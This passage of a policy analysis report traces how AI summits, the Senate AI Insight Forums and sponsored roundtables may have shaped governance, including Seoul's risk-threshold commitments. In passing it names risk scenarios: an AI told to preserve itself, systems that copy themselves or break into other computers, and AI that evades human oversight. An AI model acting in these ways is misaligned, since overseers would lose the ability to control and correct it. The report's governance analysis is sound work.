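| Joint statement by governments | The Bletchley Declaration | Caetano and Simpson-Young |
| Beginnings of new institutions | A commission for an international scientific report, but no permanent international body | Caetano and Simpson-Young; Suleyman and Schmidt |
| Publicity for UK policies | The AI Safety Institute, but no licensing system | Apollo Research, on evaluation |
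| Commitments from companies | The statement on testing; broader commitments came in Seoul | Apollo Research, on developers' responsibilities |
| Wider awareness of the risks | A discussion paper and eight roundtables | Apollo Research, on demonstrations |
| Annual summits and working groups | Further summits in Seoul and Paris | Caetano and Simpson-Young, on a working group |

GovAI's categories were so broad that any successful summit would have produced something under them. A host government nearly always wants a joint declaration, some attention for its own policies and a promise to meet again, whether or not it has read GovAI's post. Matches of this kind are therefore almost no evidence that the post had influence. Matches with its more unusual ideas would be better evidence, but Bletchley produced no licensing system, no joint pledge by companies to spend a minimum share on safety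 and no agreement to pause after a bad test result. Officials might have read all three ideas and dropped them as too controversial, so their absence is only weak evidence that the post had no influence.

GovAI's post is more likely than the other papers to have influenced the government's objectives, because Garfinkel and Heim wrote it before the objectives were published on 4 September. Apollo Research and the Gradient Institute published afterwards. Apollo quoted one of the objectives with approval, so the government may have influenced Apollo's paper more than the reverse. The later papers show which ideas were common by October, but officials may have heard fewer of them in the early summer. The similar wording in GovAI's post and the objectives is weaker evidence of influence than the timing. Garfinkel and Heim wanted governments to establish "a shared understanding of risk", and the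 first official objective was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. However, the government's original announcement had already promised a "shared approach", and diplomats write this way about most subjects.

GovAI's post is more likely to have influenced the decision to invite China, because the government could easily have decided against it. The final arrangement also resembled the one in the post, with a large meeting that included China and a smaller one that did not. UK officials defended the wide guest list with an argument similar to the one Garfinkel and Heim had made about the G7 and the OECD. But anyone who knew which countries belonged to those bodies could have made that argument, and diplomats often hold small meetings alongside large ones. The post may have strengthened the case for inviting China, but these similarities are not enough to show that it did.

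The UK government did not include GovAI's workshop among the four partner events it credited after the summit, but officials could have read the public blog post about the workshop without mentioning it. An email or briefing from that summer in which the summit team cited the workshop would be much stronger evidence of its influence than anything in the table.

### Oxford's plan for the series

The Oxford paper, a policy memo dated January 2025, has thirty authors. It draws on their own research and on an expert workshop that included representatives of the organisers of earlier summits. Like the Carnegie Endowment's workshop paper, it carries a notice that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation.

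Velasco and colleagues worried that the series would lose its focus. Seoul had the same participants as Bletchley and much the same format, but the French government expected more than 90 countries in Paris and had added subjects such as the future of work. The memo's main recommendation was to keep the summits centred on the governance of "advanced AI", meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day. They thought no other international forum specifically dealt with such systems.

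One proposal was to split the summit into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of countries with strong AI industries or expertise would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading AI companies also attending, perhaps as observers. In Track 2, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public. The argument for the split is that a small group agrees more easily but has less legitimacy than a large one, and a single meeting can't be both small and large.

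Hosting would rotate between regions, and Track 1 countries in each region would bid two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", as G20 hosts already do. A small permanent staff would keep records and track commitments from one summit to the next. Summits would be annual, with a smaller technical and ministerial meeting in between, and organisers would coordinate with the UN and the network of national AI safety institutes.

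The memo proposes rotating hosting among regions that include Africa and Latin America, but its provisional list for Track 1, made up of 15 countries and the European Union, has no country from either. If only Track 1 members can host, those two regions can never have a turn. The memo also reserves a place in Track 1 for AI companies but not for civil society. Two of its authors, one of them a main co-author, worked at Google DeepMind. Although the memo discloses this and there is a good practical reason to include the companies that build the systems, the recommendation would benefit their employer.

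### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

Oxford published the memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit and too late to change the French programme. The summit turned out to be close to the opposite of what the memo mainly recommended. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that presentations on companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city, while discussion of the International AI Safety Report was confined to a back room. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he was not there to talk about AI safety. Neither the US nor the UK signed the final statement.

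The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, had the themes of people, planet and progress. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* observes that each summit reflected the character of its host: Bletchley focused on existential risk, Paris on economic and societal impact, and New Delhi on development and inclusion. The memo had warned that this would happen if hosts kept setting the agenda alone.

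The plans for the fifth summit, in Geneva in June 2027, match the memo better in some respects:

| The memo's recommendation | What has happened since | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Keep advanced AI at the centre | Paris and New Delhi had wider themes; Geneva's are prosperity and trustworthy use | Poor |
| Separate a core group from a wider one | Two themes for Geneva, but no separate core group announced | Poor |
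| Choose hosts by regional bidding, two years ahead | Informal competition, settled 16 months ahead for Geneva | Partial |
| Previous, current and next hosts cooperate | Switzerland is working with India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Close |
| Small permanent staff | Swiss federal departments are preparing the summit | Poor |
| Annual summits with meetings in between | The gap between summits has grown from six months to 16 | Poor |
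| Coordinate with the UN | Geneva's summit will run back-to-back with a UN agency's AI event | Close |

The memo's procedure had little to do with the choice of Geneva. In Hindustan Times' *Switzerland expected to host 2027 AI Summit, announcement likely on Thursday*, an Indian official said that the first country to show interest negotiates with others who want a turn, and compared this to "putting your handkerchief on a bus seat to reserve it". The same article reported an agreement that Israel would host in 2028, but the next day the Swiss president named the UAE as the 2028 host. Under the memo's proposed rules, Switzerland could not have bid because it isn't on the provisional list of Track 1 countries, although the memo also recommended neutral venues.

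Switzerland did show interest early. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) announced the plan on 25 June 2025, almost exactly two years before the summit, though the final decision was left to the New Delhi meeting in February 2026, according to the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). A Swiss minister had already suggested the idea in Paris, about a week after the memo came out. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* quotes him as saying that a summit would help "to position Switzerland with its universities and companies". That national advantage is enough to explain the bid without the memo.

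The cooperation between hosts is the closest match. In Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*, the Swiss president described the UAE as a partner for the Geneva summit. By October 2026 he was also calling India a key partner, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). Together the three countries amount to the memo's troika, though without the name. Swiss officials have also adopted the memo's aim of continuity. They told participants at a meeting described in Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* that they wanted to help establish it for the outcomes of the series. But hosts had cooperated before the memo appeared. South Korea organised its summit jointly with the UK, and India co-chaired the one in Paris. Swiss diplomats could have based the arrangement on those precedents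 and the G20's without Oxford's suggestion.

The link with the UN also has an ordinary explanation. The memo had suggested aligning meeting schedules, and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that the summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, the annual event of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. But Switzerland already co-hosts AI for Good in Geneva, so holding the two events together saves many delegates a second trip.

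The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, AI's role in prosperity and progress for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". They superficially resemble the memo's two tracks, but almost any government hosting an AI summit would promise both benefits and safety. They are also themes for one broad gathering, and neither is limited to the most capable systems. The preparatory events will be open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, whereas the memo called for a meeting of the core group.

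The Swiss organisers also received advice from many other sources. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a statement by a Swiss ambassador at the end of the New Delhi summit, Schneider (2026) said that many governments and other groups were already sending ideas and that Switzerland had not yet chosen a focus. Any of them might have suggested the same things as Oxford before the government set its strategic direction on 12 August 2026. One of the better-documented contributions, ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), combined a roundtable with an online call that drew 55 submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. According to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*, the findings went to a Swiss government platform on 13 April, four months before the decision, so officials could have used them.

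### The closed dialogue in New Delhi

In November 2025 the Oxford group held a closed dialogue in New Delhi with Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. India's technology ministry designated the dialogue an official pre-summit event, which gave the group a more direct route to a host government. Attendees included India's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood; Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the ministry; and representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Panels covered international governance and safety, AI for social good, and the future of work. The initiative promised that the findings "will feed into deliberations for the outputs" of the summit, much as the UK had promised for its engagement events in 2023.

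Two months later, Oxford Martin School's *Governing AI for the public good* (2026) made a stronger claim, presenting the dialogue as evidence that the group was "helping set the agenda" for the summit. The group's own account from November makes this doubtful. In it, speakers at the opening session explain that the summit would focus on people, planet and progress. The Indian government had therefore already chosen its themes, and the dialogue's panels on social good and jobs fitted them well. The discussion could still have affected particular sessions or the wording of the summit's outputs.

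India's ministry gave the event its official designation before hearing what participants would say, so the label shows that officials approved of the meeting but doesn't show whether they learned from it. Participants in the dialogue wanted international rules to deal with problems such as caste-based bias in AI, which few Western papers on frontier AI discuss. If this point appeared in the summit's outputs, though, it would most likely have come from Indian officials, who already know about caste, rather than from a British university.

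The strongest evidence for the Oxford group's influence is its access to the people running the summit. During the visit, Singh and Sood also each met separately with Robert Trager, the group's director, and Henry de Zoete, one of its senior advisers. Few organisations that publish advice for summits get private meetings like these. Any record of what Singh or Sood did with the conversations would be in Indian government files.

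### Authors who had run the summits

De Zoete was also a main author of the 2025 memo. He was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024, and he led the UK's work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the AI Safety Institute. He then helped lead the UK's negotiations for Seoul. Other authors had official roles or close ties to the series. Lucia Velasco had advised Spanish ministers and prime ministers, Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, and Yi Zeng had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. Garfinkel, who co-wrote GovAI's post, was also a main co-author of the memo, so the two papers' recommendations of annual summits are not independent.

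Authors like these know which proposals a government can accept and whom to send them to, so they are more likely to have influence. Their influence is also harder to isolate, because they may be writing down what officials already think. Suppose, with invented figures, that an outsider's proposal later matches a host's decision. An investigator starts with a 20% probability that the proposal influenced the decision, and thinks a match would be 50% likely if it did and 10% likely if it didn't. The likelihood ratio of 5 raises the probability of influence to 56%.

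The investigator might start with a 50% probability that a former organiser's proposal influenced the government. But proposals from someone who knows the government's plans would often match its decisions anyway, so a match might be 80% likely with influence and 60% likely without it. That ratio of about 1.3 raises the probability only to 57%. The two claims end up about equally credible, but almost all of the probability for the former organiser's claim comes from an assumption about access. If that assumption is wrong, the match does little to support the claim.

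Such experience may also bias a paper's judgements. Velasco and colleagues call Bletchley and Seoul successful and base much of their advice on keeping what worked. They knew more than almost anyone about how those summits operated, but a main author was assessing his own work, and the workshop added the views of other organisers. The memo contains much less about whether companies and governments kept their promises.

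In its publicity, the Oxford Martin School cites affiliates in senior roles at the UK's AI Safety Institute and the EU's AI Office as a sign that research is becoming regulation. The affiliates may well have taken ideas with them. But a government may also hire people because they already agree with its policy, in which case the policy led to their appointment.

### Can better summits overcome diverging interests?

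In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption behind all this advice. They argue that international governance has failed because the main players want different things, which "better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles" cannot fix. The US hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to restrict them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Countries with smaller AI industries fear losing access to the technology, so they have little interest in strict rules.

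Wilkinson and colleagues also think governments lack the means to enforce an agreement. They cite a December 2025 estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, compared with the €1 billion the EU had allocated to implementing its AI Act. Regulators must therefore often rely on what developers choose to tell them, and countries no longer agree on whose evidence to trust. They conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter bank regulation.

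The Paris summit partly supports this argument. The US had taken part willingly in Seoul nine months earlier, but its government had since changed, and no secretariat or troika could have made Vance want to discuss safety. RUSI's commentary also mentions a Times report that the US had insisted on leaving existential risk out of the final statement. Existential risk would have been central to any Track 1 agreement, so the memo's narrower format might have failed for the same reason.

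One could reply, in defence of the Oxford paper, that the format made things worse. The US reportedly also objected to references to the environment and the UN, and many observers thought that language on diversity and inclusivity was another reason for its refusal. Those are mostly Track 2 subjects, and a separate text on advanced AI need not have mentioned them. The UK said the statement gave too little clarity on global governance and national security, the questions Track 1 was meant to handle. Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a similar lesson but went further, arguing that safety and security needed their own process because combining them with other issues at the next summit would produce weak results on every issue.

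They could also say that Chatham House holds summits to the wrong standard. Wilkinson and colleagues focus mostly on binding, enforceable agreements, and they accept that limited cooperation is possible in narrow areas. The memo describes the summits as a forum for dialogue and consensus, with no formal authority to make decisions. It also acknowledges that sustained political will matters more than any particular institutional design. By that lower standard, a declaration that both the US and China signed in 2023 was an achievement, even if neither gave up anything important.

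The best reply is in the Chatham House paper itself. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from past crises that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and contacts. They recommend preparing draft agreements, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and building networks between experts in different countries. A regular summit with a small permanent staff could help with all three, even in years when the governments attending agree on very little. The two papers still disagree about what to expect from summits in the meantime, but accepting Chatham House's forecast is a reason to want some of the arrangements Oxford proposes in place before the crisis comes.

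In late 2026 governments began to hold such talks outside the series. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting on 9 November at which governments and seven technology companies backed independent evaluations and better incident reporting. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, as Chatham House would have predicted. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that 17 states and ten developers had endorsed Macron's call by the time the secretary-general was preparing to co-host that special summit. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed a separate call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, though some countries may have signed both. The Geneva summit was still seven months away, and the series had no interim meeting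 of the kind Oxford had proposed.

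## The US Senate's AI Insight Forums and privately funded roundtables

US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, ran nine closed expert meetings called "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. The experts' written statements are also public, so anyone can compare what they asked for with what the senators recommended. Private organisations with their own interests in AI policy were arranging roundtables too, and critics of such events suspect that whoever convenes or pays for a meeting shapes its findings.

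### Nine closed forums

Schumer announced the plan in June 2023, saying that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not sufficient for AI. He and his co-hosts called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They wrote in the roadmap that they had wanted "an unvarnished discussion" between groups that rarely spoke to one another, with senators as moderators. Schumer told reporters outside the first forum that participants had "talked to each other unvarnished", according to the transcript, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*.

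The forums were less secretive than a meeting under the Chatham House Rule. The senators named the participants and asked them for written statements, and several people described the discussions to reporters. But the roadmap doesn't record who argued for what, or how many people agreed.

More than 150 experts took part in the forums, according to the working group. *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*, from Senator Heinrich's office, gives 22 experts for the first meeting, while the roadmap lists 31 people. Nine organisations on the longer list sent two people each, so Heinrich's office probably counted only one person from each. On that count, ten of the 22 came from technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and three were union leaders.

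Later forums had fewer celebrities but a similar imbalance. In *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Miller (2023) counted 13 union representatives among the 127 attendees of the first seven forums. She thought the ninth forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced. Two of its 21 participants came from civil liberties groups and one came from a union, while most of the others worked in technology or defence.

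The hosts invited every senator, but only two besides themselves attended any part of the eighth forum, and five attended part of the ninth. If the forums changed how the wider Senate thought about AI, they probably did so mostly through staff, who were also invited.

### An estimate of doom in thirty seconds

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Seven of its 17 participants ran, worked for or invested in companies. The rest came from universities, think tanks, campaign groups and a union body. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, lists 15 written statements. It has none from Huey-Meei Chang, a China specialist at Georgetown University, or Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the only union representative present.

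Schumer began by giving each participant thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities that AGI would turn out disastrously or well. Participants answered aloud in front of senators and professional rivals, whereas a Delphi study collects experts' answers anonymously. Some rejected the question, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who told Miller that doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because the outcome depends on what people choose to do.

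Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, gave a probability in double digits, while several others said zero. Russell noticed that those who said zero "coincided almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest in AI, and he was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to a discussion of extreme risk.

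Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, made the opposite accusation. Ng (2023), *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, argues that large companies exaggerate the dangers to win regulations that keep out smaller rivals, and that non-profits exaggerate them to raise money. According to Miller, other participants quickly dismissed the theory about companies. But not everyone with money at stake played down the risk. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI both submitted statements about managing catastrophic risks from their companies' products.

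Ng also estimated the risk of extinction. He put the chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at below 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems would fail to stop it at below 1%, and the chance that it would gain the means to do so at below 1%. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of one in ten million over a century. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable. If each figure were ten times too low, the risk would be one in ten thousand. The calculation also covers only one route to disaster. Bengio (2023), *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, describes others, such as a person deliberately telling a powerful AI to preserve itself, or organisations gradually handing over decisions to stay competitive.

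### The experts' proposals and the roadmap

Most of the written proposals fell between a ban on smarter-than-human AI and Ng's view that government should regulate only AI's applications. Bengio wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to demonstrate safety before full training and again before deployment. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) proposed proof of safety before release and "red lines". A system that copied itself or broke into other computers, for example, would have to come off the market immediately. The most restrictive proposal, in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), was for a coalition of countries that would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed it was safe.

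Janet Haven, head of the research institute Data & Society, thought the best way to deal with theoretical future risks was to deal with present harms. She asked for enforceable protections for civil rights and personal data (Data & Society, 2023). In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar was also wary of doomsday claims, but because they were grandiose and uncertain, and urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about them.

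The senators took up some of these ideas more fully than others:

| Written proposal | Proposed by | The senators' recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | Bengio, Russell | Committees should work out when to require evaluation before deployment |
| A way for regulators to shut systems down | Bengio, Russell | None |
| An office to license frontier AI | Bourgon | None |
| A registry of advanced chips | Bourgon | No registry, but a look at whether security mechanisms on chips are feasible |
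| More money to enforce chip export controls | Bourgon | Money for the bureau that enforces them |
| More money for the standards agency NIST | Ng, Bourgon | Money for NIST, including its AI Safety Institute |
| Rules based on computing power | Bengio in favour, Ng against | Rules based on capabilities, with other measures where tests fall short |
| Enforceable data protection | Haven | A comprehensive federal privacy law |

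Proposals that needed public money generally survived, while those that would have placed new duties on developers of frontier AI either disappeared or became subjects for committees to study. In their chapter on AI risks, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards, but didn't propose making either compulsory. Only one of the chapter's six requests to committees explicitly asks for legislation, and that legislation would support research.

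The senators also changed the forum's subject in the roadmap. They listed the eighth forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", dropping "alignment" and "doomsday" from the title, and the chapter of the same name never mentions extinction or loss of control. AGI appears in the national security chapter, where the senators asked committees to define it, assess how likely it was and how serious its risks would be, and then develop a policy. Ng had similarly proposed that agencies write out realistic disaster scenarios and estimate their probability. Both people who feared AGI and people who thought the fear absurd could support such a study, but it postponed the decisions that Bengio and Russell wanted from Congress.

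The preference for rules based on capabilities resembles the companies' own safety policies. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) offered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, as a prototype for regulation. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) described a similar framework but asked for no legislation. However, Bourgon also wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities, so people who agreed on little else supported the idea. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the companies persuaded the senators. It is easier to suspect the companies' influence in the attached conditions that any rules should protect proprietary information and allow innovation to continue.

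The most distinctive figure in the roadmap came from an earlier group of experts. The senators wanted annual federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion, and credited the number to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired that commission, attended two of the forums and argued for more government funding at the ninth. The senators' acknowledgement is good evidence that the commission influenced the roadmap. The forums may have helped by giving senators a reason to return to the commission's report.

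The roadmap's cautious text can be explained without assuming that industry controlled it. The senators had promised to identify areas of consensus, and they presented the roadmap as a complement to the work of committees. Four senators cannot write every committee's bills, and experts who disagreed as much as Ng and Bourgon were never going to agree on licensing. But a search for consensus lets anyone in the room block a proposal, and whoever draws up the invitation list decides who has that power. Technology companies were well represented, so proposals to restrict them had little chance of counting as consensus.

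### What happened after the roadmap

When the last forums ended in December 2023, Rounds said the hosts were considering "five or six" bills but wouldn't name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). He expected committees to take over. The roadmap accordingly contains no bill of its own, but it supports several already before the Senate, such as the CREATE AI Act, which would authorise a national computing resource for AI researchers.

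The Take It Down Act of May 2025 shows how hard it is to trace a result to the forums. The law made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The senators had supported considering legislation on this subject. But Congress had reason to act without the forums, because fake nude images of teenagers were already a public scandal, as Bengio mentioned in his statement.

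A separate framework from Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, none of whom had hosted the forums, gave more attention to extreme risks. MIRI's comment on the framework, *Re* (2024), welcomed it and referred back to Bourgon's forum statement. Bourgon's arguments were therefore used a second time in the Senate, though by his own organisation.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, praised the senators' grasp of the questions. But *Turning Vision into Action*, its guide to implementing the roadmap, described the need to regulate the highest-risk systems as "urgent". FLI's president had earlier presented five recommendations to the forum on innovation (Tegmark (2023), *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*).

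### Google DeepMind's nine roundtables

In 2023 Google DeepMind organised nine roundtables with civil society and social impact organisations on subjects such as national security, disability, education and the future of work. The company said on the series website, *AI Policy Discovery*, that it hoped the results would help policymakers shape AI regulation. It published a summary report and made reports from the individual roundtables available.

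Google DeepMind and its partners chose the questions together. The company's *What We Learned* says that partners brought in a more diverse group than it could have assembled alone, and designed agendas to prevent any one perspective from dominating. It also admits, as organisers rarely do, that the background reading influenced how people framed the discussion. The company had worked on that reading with its partners, so it had some influence over the discussion even when a partner hosted.

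Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was the partner for a virtual roundtable on frontier AI in July 2023. In CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”*, the centre made two main recommendations. The first was to spread expertise more evenly, especially into government, because its concentration in private companies made oversight harder. The second was to prepare for the risks by several means:

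- transparency and reporting requirements for developers
- independent organisations to test and audit models
- plans for managing AI accidents
- procedures for warning authorities and other developers about dangerous capabilities

The summary includes a disclaimer that these points don't necessarily reflect either organisation's views. It doesn't list the participants or who paid for the event.

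These recommendations would have applied reporting requirements and outside audits to Google DeepMind itself, so a company trying to avoid scrutiny would not have wanted them. But they did little to challenge Google DeepMind's existing position. In the same month, Google and other developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that included outside testing and sharing information about risks. The roundtable went further by considering mandatory reporting, but CSET's summary includes no licensing system, limits on training or power to withdraw a model. If Ng was right that heavy compliance costs protect large companies from smaller competitors, even the stricter recommendations could have suited Google.

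The clearest effect was on the participants. People from one roundtable formed a working group that met twice and produced two outputs, and others found shared interests to pursue. This is process use, meaning an effect of taking part in the discussions, and it doesn't show that any government adopted a recommendation.

### The Federation of American Scientists and its funder

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, has run a series on how AI affects other global risks, with FLI as a partner and a funder. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, which FAS published in January 2026, covers a forum on AGI held in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025, but its opening page mistakenly describes a June 2025 roundtable on AI and biology. FAS probably reused the page from a report on the earlier event.

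The error matters because the page also describes the funder's role. It credits an FLI employee, Hamza Chaudhry, with the first of three background papers, on risks from AI and biology. But the first paper printed in the report is about the meaning of AGI and is by Oliver Stephenson of FAS. A reader who relied on the opening page would think FLI had written the introduction to the September discussion. If the page is accurate about June, FLI wrote the introduction to the biology roundtable.

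About 80 people, including Democratic Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, attended the September forum under the Chatham House Rule. FAS and FLI asked them what AGI might look like, how it could affect national security and competition with China, and which "no-regrets" actions the government could take to prepare. A no-regrets action would be worthwhile however quickly AI advances.

FAS drew up six policy options from the discussion and its own analysis. The government could:

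- define advanced AI by what it can do, with signs to watch for
- build its own capacity to evaluate AI systems
- run war games and plan for emergencies
- set up secure channels through which AI companies can report problems
- create a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies

FAS wrote that no individual participant had necessarily endorsed these options, and it didn't report how many supported each.

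The options are much milder than FLI's own position. FLI published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and its response to the Senate roadmap accused large technology companies of an "out-of-control race". None of the six options would pause, license or otherwise restrict AI development, so if FLI meant its funding to buy support for a pause, it got very little. FAS even suggested that companies should be able to report incidents without fear of "unclear or punitive responses".

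FLI's interests are easier to see in the choice of question. The organisers asked how the government should prepare for AGI, so the discussion was likely to produce a list of preparations. Stephenson's paper fairly described the view that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly, like electricity. FAS also noted the view that AGI is too distant or incoherent to deserve much attention from policymakers, but anyone who held it would have had little use for the six options. They might also have questioned the label "no-regrets", because war games and a new coordination hub take money and officials' time. Ng had made a similar objection to the Senate, warning that leaders with limited time for AI could neglect real problems if they worried about imaginary ones.

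The presence of Foster and Lieu shows that the organisers had access to Congress, but not that either representative took up any of the options.

### Two sponsors with similar recommendations

The CSET and FAS reports overlap heavily, even though one sponsor was a leading AI developer and the other was a group that had called for a pause. Both reports recommend more technical expertise in government, independent testing, plans for emergencies and better channels for companies to report dangers. This is some evidence that these ideas didn't depend on either sponsor's interests, though the events took place two years apart and experts in Washington may have been repeating ideas they had heard from one another.

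Neither report recommends limits on how powerful AI systems may become. That omission suited Google DeepMind but not FLI. Both reports were written for policymakers, so the organisers may have chosen measures that officials could adopt without a major political fight. The Senate roadmap was similarly cautious, even though no company or campaign group had convened the forums behind it.

Public conveners also have interests. In opening remarks of about 450 words at the national security forum, Schumer referred to China or its government and investors eight times, according to Miller. He then asked Schmidt the first few questions, which were about how to keep America's military advantage. Participants spent little time discussing whether the government should buy more military AI. Matthew Biggs, the only union leader there, reminded the others that they were talking about "billions and billions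 of taxpayer dollars".

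## Risk thresholds from Seoul to Paris

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risk they would accept from their frontier models, and to publish those limits before the Paris summit in February 2025. Neither the companies nor the governments present settled what such a limit should look like. Experts convened by the University of California, Berkeley, and the OECD tried to work this out after the political promise had been made.

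### What the companies promised

The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024, each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to monitor how close their models come to crossing them. If a company can't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it agreed not to develop or deploy that model (full text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

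The effect of that last duty depends on where each company sets the threshold. Companies can base it on the model's capabilities, their estimate of the risk, their safeguards, the setting in which people will use the model, or anything else that affects the risk. The text adds only that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The commitments are voluntary, and the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* notes that nobody can enforce them.

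Three kinds of threshold were under discussion at the time, and a company could keep its promise by choosing any of them. A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent. A risk threshold combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The American aviation regulator, for example, accepts no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing.

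The companies gave one reason for this freedom, "the evolving state of the science". They had no reliable way to estimate the risks of a new model, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), published the following month, notes that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds when deciding whether to release models. Some already had frameworks based on capabilities, which a single formula might have forced them to rewrite. Open wording was probably also the easiest way to get 16 competitors to agree. CFG, a European think tank, had proposed a fixed number. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* urged governments to treat any model trained with 10²⁵ or more operations as high-risk. That would have been simple to check, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

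Governments made a looser promise the next day. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union planned to identify thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before Paris, according to the text published by the Australian Government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They said such thresholds might cover AI that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or AI that evades human oversight. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as an agreement "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers had not gone that far, since they could still reject every proposal in Paris.

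### The Berkeley roundtable and workshop

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity held a roundtable on campus on 12 November 2024 and published a draft paper later that month. The center discussed the draft at an online workshop on 16 December. The final version, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025), came out in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

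The participants came from universities, companies, civil society and government. Raman and colleagues name 32 of them, including Stuart Russell, and add "and others", but don't give affiliations or show who attended which meeting. Readers must look people up to learn how many worked for AI developers. According to the acknowledgements, participants "do not necessarily endorse the recommendations or considerations included here". This disclaimer protects people who disagreed, but readers can't tell which recommendations they opposed.

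Raman and colleagues are more open about what the consultation changed. The November draft dealt only with capabilities that malicious users could exploit. After the workshop, they extended the scope to gradual social harms such as large-scale discrimination and job losses, and added case studies to show that thresholds could work in practice. They credit the changes to the workshop, emailed comments and the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The documented effect of the meetings was therefore on the paper, not on a government.

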